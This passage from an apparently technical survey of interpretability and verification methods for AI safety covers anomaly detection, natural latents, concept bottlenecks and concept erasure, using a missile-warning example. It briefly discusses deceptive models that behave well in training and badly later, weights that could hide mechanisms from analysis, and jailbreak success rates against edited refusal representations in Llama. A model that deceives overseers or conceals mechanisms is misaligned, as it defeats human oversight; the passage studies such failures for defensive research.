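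A deceptive model is a harder case because it might pursue the same goal by behaving well in training and badly later. Whether it acts "for the same reason" both times depends on how finely we describe its reasons. ARC hopes the mechanisms behind the two behaviors will still differ. During training, the model's answers would vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stayed fixed, but later its answers would vary with its strategy.

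There is little evidence for or against this approach. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, trained various detectors on the internal features of deliberately "quirky" language models. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks but not on all. They did not use heuristic explanations, so the results show more about how hard the problem is than about whether ARC's solution works. An ARC researcher writes in a 2026 post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

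### When the estimate is wrong

ARC's answer to the danger of unnoticed connections is that if a network behaves in a way that a sound default estimate makes very unlikely, some structure must be responsible, and an argument describing that structure would correct the estimate. In *returning to arc*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that such explanations exist. But he puts the chance that finding them is tractable for neural networks below 50 percent, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Even if the principle is correct, it doesn't help predict surprises, because people may find the explanation only afterward, as the Air Force did with the alarm at Thule.

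There is also no accepted test of when to trust an estimator. Comparing estimates with sampling improves on the informal list of six properties because it produces numbers that outsiders can check. But it works only where sampling can find the right answer, so nobody can use it to check the estimates that would matter most, such as a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

The problem gets worse if developers train a model to lower its estimated risk, as ARC ultimately hopes to do. Training could lower the estimate by making the model safer, or by finding weights for which the estimate is too low. In the noise example, such weights would make the errors line up while the estimate still treated them as independent. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a model's weights could hide a mechanism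 in this way, no efficient analysis of the finished network would reveal it. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each structure as it forms. That avoids the theoretical obstacle, but ARC acknowledges in its 2026 post that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

An estimate can support at most the second of the three grades, that a system works robustly. It can give grounds for that because it takes account of inputs nobody has tried. It can't show that a system provably works robustly, because it rests on the unproved assumption that the connections it leaves out don't matter.

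Even the second grade depends on the distribution of inputs. ARC is willing to learn that distribution from samples because nothing has shaped nature to fool people, as training may have shaped a model to do. The moon's echoes in 1960 were natural, but if an engineer fitted the distribution to recordings with no echo above 0.9, the estimated chance of a false alarm from h2 could still come out close to zero.

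## Theorems on which representations capable models share

Certificates, compact proofs and heuristic estimates all describe what a network computes, so they can't show that h1 tracks approaching missiles rather than a proxy for them. Wentworth hopes to settle what a variable means by linking it to human concepts. If every capable model and every human brain had to form the same internal variable, engineers could trust the model's variable to match what people mean by "a nuclear exchange has begun".

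### Wentworth's candidate argument

He assumes that the model predicts well in unfamiliar conditions, and his argument also relies on two properties that he would like someone to prove. The assumption rules out some objections that no proof could answer, such as that the laws of physics might suddenly change and the idea of a nuclear exchange might stop making sense.

The first property is that the training data contain a "real pattern". At a minimum, a model that uses the pattern should predict better than one that assumes as little as possible about the data. Wentworth also wants a correspondence principle, under which any later model would have to agree with the pattern wherever the pattern has predicted correctly so far, or else predict less well than it could. In physics, for example, general relativity has to agree with Newton's theory of gravity wherever Newton's theory predicted correctly.

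Wentworth calls the second property convergent factorization. If the data fall into clusters, a system that predicts them will probably keep track of which cluster each item belongs to, and will need this information often. He expects the system to store the cluster's identity separately, because mixing it with other information would interfere with its predictions. He wants a theorem showing that a wide range of systems, including the human brain, separate out the same variable. Brain scans might then confirm that the model's variable matches the one people's words refer to.

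Most of this is still unproven, and Wentworth offers both properties as targets for mathematicians. Applying a theorem about a wide range of systems to the human brain looks especially uncertain, because mathematics alone can't settle whether the brain satisfies the theorem's conditions. But several related results do have proofs, and Wentworth co-authored one of the closest.

### Natural latents

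Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They make identical predictions about two observable things, X1 and X2, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. The answer depends on two conditions:

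- A latent L mediates between X1 and X2 if they are independent given L. Once you know L, learning X1 tells you nothing more about X2.
- A latent is redundant if X1 alone determines it and X2 alone determines it.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost exactly the same value. It also mediates because, once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about the motions in a distant chunk.

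The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. The exact case has a short proof when the redundant latent, L′, has a limited number of possible values. Because L′ is redundant, there are functions f and g with

L′ = f(X1) = g(X2).

Suppose L has some particular value, and let p be the probability, given that value, that L′ equals v. Since f(X1) and g(X2) are always equal, the probability that both equal v is also p. But X1 and X2 are independent given L, so f(X1) and g(X2) are independent too, and the probability that both equal v is p × p. Therefore

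p = p²,

which is true only if p is 0 or 1. The probabilities of all the possible values must add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1. Once L is known, L′ is fixed.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so every mediator Bob could use determines it. Conversely, if every mediator determines her latent, it must be redundant. Bob could use all of X1 or all of X2 as his latent, since each trivially mediates between X1 and X2. Each must therefore determine Alice's latent on its own, which is the definition of redundancy. Among latents that mediate, only the natural ones are guaranteed to be determined by whichever mediator Bob uses. Two natural latents for the same pair of observables always determine each other.

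### Two batches of coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare, because they require some function of X1 to equal some function of X2 every time. For a simple approximate case, suppose a coin's probability of heads, or bias, is either 0.3 or 0.7, and both are equally likely. X1 is one batch of 100 flips and X2 is another.

The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once you know it. It is also very nearly redundant, because a single batch almost always reveals it. A typical batch from the 0.3 coin has 30 heads, which is about 5 × 10¹⁴ times as likely with that coin as with the other. Guessing 0.7 whenever a batch has at least 50 heads, and 0.3 otherwise, is wrong about once in 64,000 batches.

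The approximate version of the theorem measures errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the average uncertainty about L′ that remains after seeing just one of the observables. The mediation error, ε_med, is how much X1 and X2 still reveal about each other when L is known. With two observables, the remaining uncertainty about L′ for someone who knows L is at most

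ε_med + 2·ε_red.

Here ε_med is 0 and ε_red is about 0.00006 bits, so the bound is about 0.00013 bits, compared with one bit of uncertainty about the bias before any flips. Any mediator Bob uses therefore almost completely determines which coin they have.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case in which the bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. They ask how well the bias determines the median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, which gives a bound of 0.12. Most of the error comes from nearly fair coins, whose two batches can easily have different majorities.

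### From coins to a nuclear warning

To apply the theorem to the Moonrise Problem, let X1 be a day's newspapers and X2 the day's satellite pictures. The fact that a nuclear exchange has begun would probably show up clearly in both, so it is close to redundant. It doesn't mediate between them, because they also have the weather, the season and ordinary wars in common, so it isn't a natural latent for this pair. The theorem still gives an argument for presence, because it needs only redundancy here. Any variable that explains everything the newspapers and pictures have in common must also determine whether an exchange has begun.

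The approximate version is much weaker for rare events. Suppose the chance that a nuclear exchange has begun on a given day is one in a million. The total uncertainty about it is about 0.00002 bits, so even a latent with no information about nuclear exchanges would satisfy a bound of 0.00013 bits, like the one for the coin. The mediation error also has to be tiny, and it includes every connection between the newspapers and the pictures that the model does not capture. Leaving out a slight relation between crop reports and photographs of fields could make the bound useless.

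The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also demanding if Alice stands for people and Bob for a model that predicts better than they do. Alice and Bob only have to agree about the chosen observables, but the theorem covers only the cases their shared predictions allow for. In the missile detector, if both give zero probability to echoes above 0.9, then h1 and the output y are always equal in those cases. Each determines the other, so the theorem treats them as the same latent, although they differ at moonrise. Here Wentworth has to rely on his assumption that the model predicts well in unfamiliar conditions, and Alice's predictions have to be equally good.

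The guarantee also depends on the choice of observables. If X1 and X2 were the readings from Thule's lower and upper radar fans, the natural latent might be that a large object was rising. Air Force officers and their computer could have shared this concept perfectly, and the alarm would still have sounded. The theorem shows when a concept can be translated between agents, but engineers must still decide which concept they want.

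Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that different minds will tend to use the same concepts. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so they expect a system with limited capacity to use it when predicting one thing from another. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that can't rely on any single input has a reason to track it. They present this as an intuition and support it with observations, such as that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Their theorems establish how two latents are related if both agents have them, but not whether training will produce them.

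### What capable agents must contain

Another line of work derives what an agent must know from what it can do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that adapt to changes in their environment, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue many different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weaken the assumptions. In the table, regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible.

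| Source | What the agent must do | Main restrictions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Decide with low regret after every one of a large set of known changes | Its decisions don't affect the environment | Its decisions reveal an approximate causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | Achieve goals with up to n steps, with limited regret on each | It sees the full state and never acts at random | Its choices reveal the odds of each event |
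| Cifuentes | The same, with regret below one half | The goals refer to true states, even if the agent can't see them | The same, with a larger error |
| Nayebi | Bet on future observations with low average regret | The bets must test the distinction in question | Its memory must keep most of the tested distinctions |

Richens and Everitt study an agent that is told what has changed when someone alters one or more variables in its environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. In the proof, they mix different changes in varying proportions and record the proportions at which the agent's best decision switches. For almost all environments, these switching points are enough to work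 out which variables affect which, and how strongly.

For a warning system, one of the changes might be that the moon is now above the horizon. A system that made the right decision after every change of this kind would have to contain a causal model that includes the moon. But this doesn't help an engineer show that the system will handle the moonrise, because the theorem assumes that ability. She needs an argument that starts from the system's internals and reaches a conclusion about its behaviour. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is sufficient for finding good decisions after such changes, so someone could compute the right alarm from the causal model. But the system might compute its alarm in some other way.

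### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

An invented example illustrates the 2025 theorem. Suppose that pushing a button opens a door with some unknown probability P. An agent first pulls one of two levers, and the button is then pushed 100 times. If it pulled the left lever, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it pulled the right lever, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A capable agent pulls the lever that makes success more likely. If it pulls the right lever for every k up to 29 and the left lever from 30 on, then P must be about 0.3. Anyone can therefore estimate P by giving the agent the goal for each k in turn and observing which lever it pulls, without looking inside it.

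Richens and colleagues proved that this works for every action and every possible result in a finite environment where the rules never change and the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every goal with up to n steps, the error in each estimated probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.07 when n is 101 and at most 0.007 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must encode the probabilities of events accurately if it can handle long enough sequences of steps.

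This guarantee is also weakest for rare events. If P is 0.0001, the bound with n = 101 is 0.0014, which is fourteen times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with limited foresight or some regret may not need to learn about unlikely events. They also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no model. Such an agent can be perfect even if its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities.

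The researchers trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the environment model recovered from their choices was still fairly accurate on average. This suggests the result doesn't depend much on flawless competence, at least in small environments.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random. The extended theorem requires regret below one half, because an agent that chooses its lever by tossing a coin always does at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. He also showed that the result holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to it.

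That is less impressive than it sounds, as Cifuentes explains. The goals are stated in terms of the true states, so to choose the right lever the agent has to know the odds that the door will open, even if it can never see the door. After that it can act at random until it has succeeded or failed, without finding out which. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world. This matters for a warning system because engineers can usually train and test it only on recordings, which don't include what produced each echo.

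### Distinctions that the tests never require

Nayebi deals with agents that see only part of their environment, and he states the goals in terms of observations. An agent bets on whether some event will occur in its future observations if it takes certain actions. Suppose a raid and a moonrise have produced the same latest radar reading after different earlier readings. The chance that the next few readings will show a fast approach is 90 percent after the raid and 10 percent after the moonrise. An agent whose memory merges the two histories has to bet the same way in both cases, or randomise in the same way, so its average regret on this pair is at least 44 percent.

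An agent with low regret on such pairs must therefore distinguish their members. But if one pair in a thousand is like this, merging the members of every such pair might add only 0.04 percentage points to the average regret. An agent that always confuses raids with moonrises could then pass an evaluation that accepts an average regret of 0.1 percent. If the evaluation contains no moonrises, the agent need not distinguish them from raids. Nayebi says that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

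He also proved that two agents with almost no regret on the same tests must have the same memory, up to a relabelling of its states, if both memories are minimal. A memory is minimal if it makes only the distinctions the tests require. Of these theorems, this one is closest to Wentworth's hope that different systems arrive at the same variable, but large networks are unlikely to have minimal memories. Even the small missile detector isn't minimal if it keeps the idle unit h3.

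### Which variable is which?

Identifiability theorems assume that hidden variables produced the observations. They concern whether a learner that fits the observations perfectly must have recovered those variables. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) notes that many ways of separating the variables can often fit the same data equally well. Usually, a learner can at best recover the individual variables without their original order or scale, and the rescaling may be nonlinear.

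If two hidden quantities are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, plotting them against each other gives a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud leaves it unchanged, so it can't be used to identify the directions of the original quantities. Theorems need further assumptions to exclude such rotations. Even then, someone has to match each recovered variable to a concept. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts* does this by working out which variable corresponds to which concept and then fitting a separate regression for each concept. This requires some labelled examples, which engineers don't have for a nuclear exchange.

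*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) aims to recover only certain concepts, using data from several environments that differ in those concepts. It proves that if two representations generate the same data, and agree on two tables describing how each environment relates to the concepts and to their values, then they give each concept the same value for every observation. The representations can differ in all other respects.

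This is closer to what an engineer needs, because she cares about one concept rather than everything the model has learned. But the theorem compares idealised representations that account for the data exactly. It doesn't show that a large network trained to predict newspapers and radar readings will contain either of them. She would also need environments that differ in the concept she cares about, and if that concept is a nuclear exchange, she only has environments without one.

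### Evidence that networks converge

Trained networks may still converge on similar representations for reasons that no theorem yet explains. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that as models become more capable and learn more tasks, their representations approach a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. For example, a language model's representation of a caption resembles a vision model's representation of the picture it describes. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that different networks arrive at similar concepts.

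Later work weakens that evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores tend to be higher for deeper or wider networks, regardless of what the networks have learned. They corrected for this by comparing each score with chance scores from shuffled data, and most of the apparent convergence in the representations' overall shape disappeared. Representations still matched to a significant extent in which items were close neighbours, even across pictures and text, but not in the distances between those items.

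Two networks could therefore both place one missile test near other missile tests and still share no direction that represents missiles. This similarity is real, but it isn't enough for an alarm that reads its value from one direction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers don't agree on what the representations are supposed to converge to. It also reports that better performance goes with greater similarity only when similarity is measured by the overlap between nearest neighbours.

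*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves convergence in an idealised mathematical model of learning, where the representations align perfectly. It also finds that most of the solutions with the lowest possible error don't align this way. Accurate prediction therefore isn't enough to produce a shared representation even in this favourable case, and the alignment must come from whatever leads training to one lowest-error solution rather than another. This is a problem for Wentworth's argument, which relies on predictive ability and includes little about how training works.

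*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique of the hypothesis, argues that similarity also can't determine what a representation is about, because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a variable is high for both missiles and the rising moon. It might represent missiles and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "a missile or the moon". Measures based on how representations vary together can't distinguish the two, because the variable behaves the same way under both descriptions. Even perfect similarity with a second network that had the same variable would leave the question open. The critique suggests that a better account would look at how a system uses a representation in its tasks. In a missile warning system, an alarm at moonrise counts as an error because the alarm is for detecting missiles.

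### From recoverable information to a variable the model uses

A theorem can show that someone can recover certain information from a model without showing that the model's output depends on a variable that holds this information. Imagine an agent that consists entirely of a huge table, which lists the right action for every goal and every possible history. The method of Richens and colleagues would recover from this table the probability that the door opens, as it would from any other capable agent. But no entry contains that probability, which is a fact about all the entries together. An engineer would have no single variable to patch, because altering one entry would change only one answer.

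Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that their theorem proves that the agent's policy, the rule that selects its actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for anything specific, such as planning. Real networks are far too small to be tables of this kind, so they have to compress the information they store. Compression probably favours reusable variables, but none of these theorems shows that it does.

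Researchers still have to intervene on a network to show that it uses a representation. Richens and Everitt mention a network trained to predict legal Othello moves. Researchers found that its activations represented the board linearly. When they changed this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the new board, even for boards outside the range of its training. This is much better evidence that the network uses the representation than recovering the board from its predicted moves would be.

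Richens and colleagues warn that arguments of this type can be circular. They argue that requiring an agent to respond correctly whenever someone changes its representation is almost the same as assuming that it has a causal model. The objection is fair if a theorem assumes the correct responses. It matters less in the Othello experiment, where the researchers observed the responses and could have found that the network ignored their changes.

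Wentworth's own design partly avoids the problem. His engineers would find the latent variable in the model and connect the alarm to it, so the alarm would depend on that variable by construction. They would still need a function that turns the variable into a yes or no about nuclear exchange. The theorem about mediators guarantees that such a function exists for any mediator, but the function could be extremely complicated. For example, the whole text of the day's newspapers is a mediator, and extracting the answer from it requires a function that can interpret written language.

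If the function is complicated, it performs most of the computation itself, as the flexible alignment maps did in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Engineers would then have to learn the function from examples, which is the supervised training that Wentworth wanted to avoid. He needs convergent factorization to prevent this. If the model stores the variable separately, a simple function can read it, and engineers have much less to learn from examples.

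None of these theorems proves that a model will store the variable separately. Nayebi's result on convergence comes close, but it allows any relabelling of an agent's memory states. Suppose a minimal memory has to record whether a missile is approaching and whether the moon is up. One agent might store two digits, one for the missile and one for the moon, while another numbers the four combinations from 1 to 4 in any order. The two memories agree up to relabelling, as the theorem requires, and both determine whether a missile is approaching. But only the first has a separate variable for the missile that an engineer could connect to an alarm.

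## Building the intended representation into the model

Engineers who can't count on a trained model to keep the missile variable separate can design the model so that it has to. A concept bottleneck model computes its answer in two steps. An encoder e turns the input x into scores for a list of named concepts, c, and a head g turns those scores into the output:

c = e(x), y = g(c).

The head receives only the scores c, so two inputs with the same scores get the same output, and copying the scores from one input to another copies the output too. Both statements hold exactly for every possible input, whatever training does to the weights. The claim of use therefore has a one-line proof from the architecture, while Hadad and colleagues' verifier needed minutes to certify a circuit around three images.

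Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this design on two tasks. For 36,369 knee X-rays, the concepts were clinical signs such as bone spurs, and the output was a four-level grade of arthritis. For photographs of birds, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour, and the output was the species. Accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks, and it improved significantly when people corrected wrong concept scores and the model updated its answer to match.

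The proof is easy because it puts no condition on the encoder. In the original missile detector, the alarm depends only on y. An engineer could name y "threat", call it a bottleneck, and prove that the alarm relies only on "threat" for every input. The moon would still give y = 0.5 and set off the alarm. The design guarantees that the alarm uses y, but whether y represents a threat depends on the encoder's training, which needs labelled examples, and none exist for a nuclear exchange.

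### What the concept scores respond to

Even with plenty of labels, an encoder may learn something other than the intended concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) traced scores back to the image and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. The bird data made this fairly likely because every training photograph of a species had the same concept labels. An encoder could therefore recognise the species by any feature and then output its labelled wing colour. In the bird experiment, the researchers also gave concept errors a weight of only 0.01 in training, compared with 1 for the X-rays, and they acknowledge that the results depend heavily on this weight.

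The problem occurs in other datasets too. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* describes three measures of whether a concept score changes when someone alters an unrelated part of the input. Many models used in practice failed. Heidemann (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models*, found that when two concepts nearly always occur together, a model may learn only one and use it to predict the other. An encoder trained on the missile recordings could do the same with "strong echo" and "missile". Heidemann got promising early results by training a separate model for each concept and giving extra weight to images that show only one of the two. For the missile encoder, that remedy would require recordings of strong echoes without missiles, and an engineer who had them would already know about the problem.

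### Leakage

A concept score can also be correct and still carry information beyond the concept. Suppose the missile detector has a bottleneck with one concept, "not approaching", and a score above 0.5 means yes. Some missiles in the training data cross the radar's view without approaching it. Their correct label is "not approaching", the same as for an airliner on a similar path, so the concept alone can't distinguish them, but the alarm should sound only for the missiles.

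If these missiles return echoes above 0.9, training can produce a model that gets around this. The encoder gives objects that aren't approaching a score of 0.73 when the echo is above 0.9 and 0.71 otherwise. The head sounds the alarm for scores below 0.5 or above 0.72. The model gets every concept right, and it gets every answer right on the training data. At moonrise the score is 0.73, which correctly means "not approaching", but the alarm still sounds.

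Researchers call this leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that learned concept scores encode information beyond the concepts, and that the natural ways of preventing this don't fully work. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly harm accuracy.

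One way to expose extra information in a model's concept scores is to keep only the concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer and check whether their scores still predict it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* extends this test to the whole bottleneck. The researcher ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer and, starting with the least correlated, trains one simple classifier on the true values and another on the model's scores. If the second predicts the answer better, the scores contain information that the concepts don't.

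The same comparison can be made in bits. Write I(A; B) for the mutual information between A and B, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Ĉ is the model's score for a concept, C is the concept's true value, and Y is the right answer. If half the objects that aren't approaching are missiles, then among those objects the true concept carries no information about the right answer, and the leaky score carries a full bit.

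Estimating these quantities for a real network is harder. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested an information-based measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leak. The stability of the measurements depended on which classifier they used for the estimate, so a low reading can mean that the classifier missed the leak.

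*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, with one training run each. The first column of figures shows how much more information the scores contain about the answer than the true concepts do. The second shows how much more information the scores contain about each other than the true concepts contain about each other.

| Design | What it computes | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
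|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | One score per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | A list of numbers per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | A probability distribution per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | How well concepts and answer fit together | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Like the idle unit h3 in the missile detector, its concepts can be accurate without affecting the answer. Low leakage is evidence that the concept scores are clean, but it isn't evidence that the model uses them unless the architecture also forces the answer to go through them.

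### What a strict bottleneck costs

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this a hard concept bottleneck model. In the missile detector, 0.71 and 0.73 both become 1, which removes the leak. Leakage is still possible when there are many concepts. Telling 200 bird species apart takes less than eight bits, while 112 yes-or-no attributes can carry up to 112 bits, so an encoder could still pass extra information to the head by getting a few attributes wrong. But these errors would be in named concepts, so people could find them by comparing the scores with labels.

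Rounding lowers accuracy whenever the concept list is incomplete. With one rounded concept, the missile detector must either miss every missile that crosses its view or sound the alarm for every airliner that does. Richer scores, such as those in concept embedding models, recover some of the lost accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck* notes that they tend to leak more. Other designs add a bypass, so that the answer is g(c, s), where s is an unrestricted description of the input. The proof of use no longer applies to these designs. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage*, forcing such a model to rely on its bottleneck alone can make its answers substantially worse.

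For a warning system, a loss of accuracy seems preferable to a leak, because ordinary tests reveal it but usually miss a leak. The engineers can respond to the lost accuracy by adding a concept, such as "follows a ballistic path", but someone has to think of that concept first. The list of concepts therefore has the same weakness that Smith found in specifications.

### Removing what the model must not use

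An engineer can also remove information that the alarm must not depend on, such as whether the echo exceeds 0.9. If every path to the output runs through one layer, and the activations there contain no information about echo strength, nothing computed from them can contain any, so she wouldn't need to analyse the later layers.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved this problem exactly for linear predictors, which multiply the activations by weights and add a constant. Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor of the concept has a lower average penalty than always giving the same answer, whichever convex penalty is used. A penalty is convex if the penalty for an average prediction is never more than the average of the penalties. They proved that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when all groups, such as strong echoes and weak echoes,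 have the same mean activations.

Half of the proof is short. Within one group, the average penalty is at least the penalty for the group's average prediction. The predictor is linear, so that average prediction depends only on the group's mean. If all the groups have the same mean, they also have the same average prediction, and always predicting that average does at least as well as the predictor.

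It follows that a small edit can erase the concept. If μ is the mean of all the activations, the edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all edits that remove this correlation with a linear map and a constant, this one has the smallest mean squared change. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept.

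The guarantee covers only linear predictors, so later nonlinear layers can still recover the concept. Suppose one activation, a, is always 0 for weak echoes and is equally often 1 and −1 for strong ones. Its mean is 0 for both kinds of echo, so a linearly guards echo strength. But two ReLU units in the next layer can compute ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a), whose sum is 0 for weak echoes and 1 for strong ones.

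Even a single threshold can distinguish strong echoes from weak ones when the means are equal. Suppose that for strong echoes a is 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. The means are still equal, but an alarm that sounds when a exceeds 0.5 would sound for 90 percent of strong echoes and no weak ones. The theorem doesn't cover this case because counting alarms isn't a convex penalty. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about rankings and distinguishes equal means over all the data from equal means within each class of the task.

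In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an early language model, and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised members of a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the gap rose to 0.158. This may be because the gap compares men and women within a profession, whereas the edit equalises their means over all professions together.

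They also used erasure to test whether language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They removed this information from each layer in turn and measured how well the model still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions had no effect. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, which they attribute to damage to other information. Their own method probably does some damage too, since it raised the figure for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 for a predictor that uses only token frequencies. The experiment is good evidence that the models use information about parts of speech, but it can't show how much they rely on it.

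### Is complete erasure possible?

A guarantee about a neural network would have to hold against non-linear predictors, since the network's later layers are non-linear. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, claim that no useful edit can meet this standard. Their theorem assumes only that the activations X have finite variance and that the concept Z is categorical and statistically related to X. They measure the damage from an edit r as the mean squared distance between r(X) and X. By their theorem, any edit that makes r(X) independent of Z but still lets r(X) vary does more damage than replacing every activation with the overall mean, which would itself erase all the information in the activations.

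The theorem is false as stated, and the missile detector's inputs give a counterexample. Let x1 and x2 be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let Z be whether x1 exceeds 0.9. Replacing x1 with 0.5 and leaving x2 alone removes all information about Z and keeps the closing speed exactly. The damage from this edit is the variance of x1, which is 1/12, while replacing both inputs with their means does twice as much damage. The proof wrongly treats r(X) as constant once Z is known. Independence means only that r(X) has the same distribution for every value of Z, so r(X) can still vary once Z is known.

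The 2026 version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, still claims in its abstract that erasure without loss of benign abilities is infeasible in the general non-linear setting. Belrose and colleagues make a weaker conjecture that is easier to defend. They suggest that nobody can do this efficiently without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, because activations could in the worst case hide a concept cryptographically. On their view, a good edit may exist but be too hard to find.

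*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much information an edit can keep when it completely erases a concept from a representation. The result assumes that the number of possible representations is finite and larger than the number of concept groups, and that no two groups share a representation. Under these assumptions, complete erasure is always possible, and the edit keeps at most H(X|A), the uncertainty about the representation X that remains once the concept A is known.

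Suppose there are eight equally likely representations, four for strong echoes and four for weak ones, so identifying one takes three bits. An edit can pair each strong-echo representation with a weak-echo one and give both the same output. This removes the one bit about echo strength and keeps the other two, which is the most that any edit removing echo strength can keep. But the choice of pairs determines what those two bits mean, and a careless pairing could mix up different closing speeds. The limit also isn't always reachable when the strong-echo and weak-echo representations have different distributions.

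*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called the general problem largely open, and newer methods have made progress without solving it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains a network to compress the activations into a code that is independent of the concept, and to reconstruct them from the code and the concept. If the reconstruction is perfect and the independence exact, even non-linear predictors cannot recover the concept from the code. But no finite sample can confirm exact independence, because it is a property of the whole input distribution. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) keeps the edited activations close to those that natural inputs produce, which reduces the damage to other information.

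Yang and colleagues' experiments are more useful than their theorem. They trained small edits to the internals of Llama 3.1 8B so that it would refuse harmful requests. With one method, ordinary harmful requests succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, but disguised ones succeeded 44.9 percent of the time on average. When they also trained the model to name the harmful concept in a request before answering, the average fell to 10.4 percent, though requests disguised as computer code still succeeded 36 percent of the time. Contrary to their reading, the original failures don't support the theorem, because the edits never made the activations independent of harmfulness. A different method, which edited the concept directly, held the average to 9.3 percent, but the model then solved only 7.3 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about 55 percent for the trained edits.

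### Networks with few connections

A third way to design a model for checking is to simplify the whole network without specifying its concepts. Verification-aware training did something like this for a stand-in, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did it for the language model itself in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many units.

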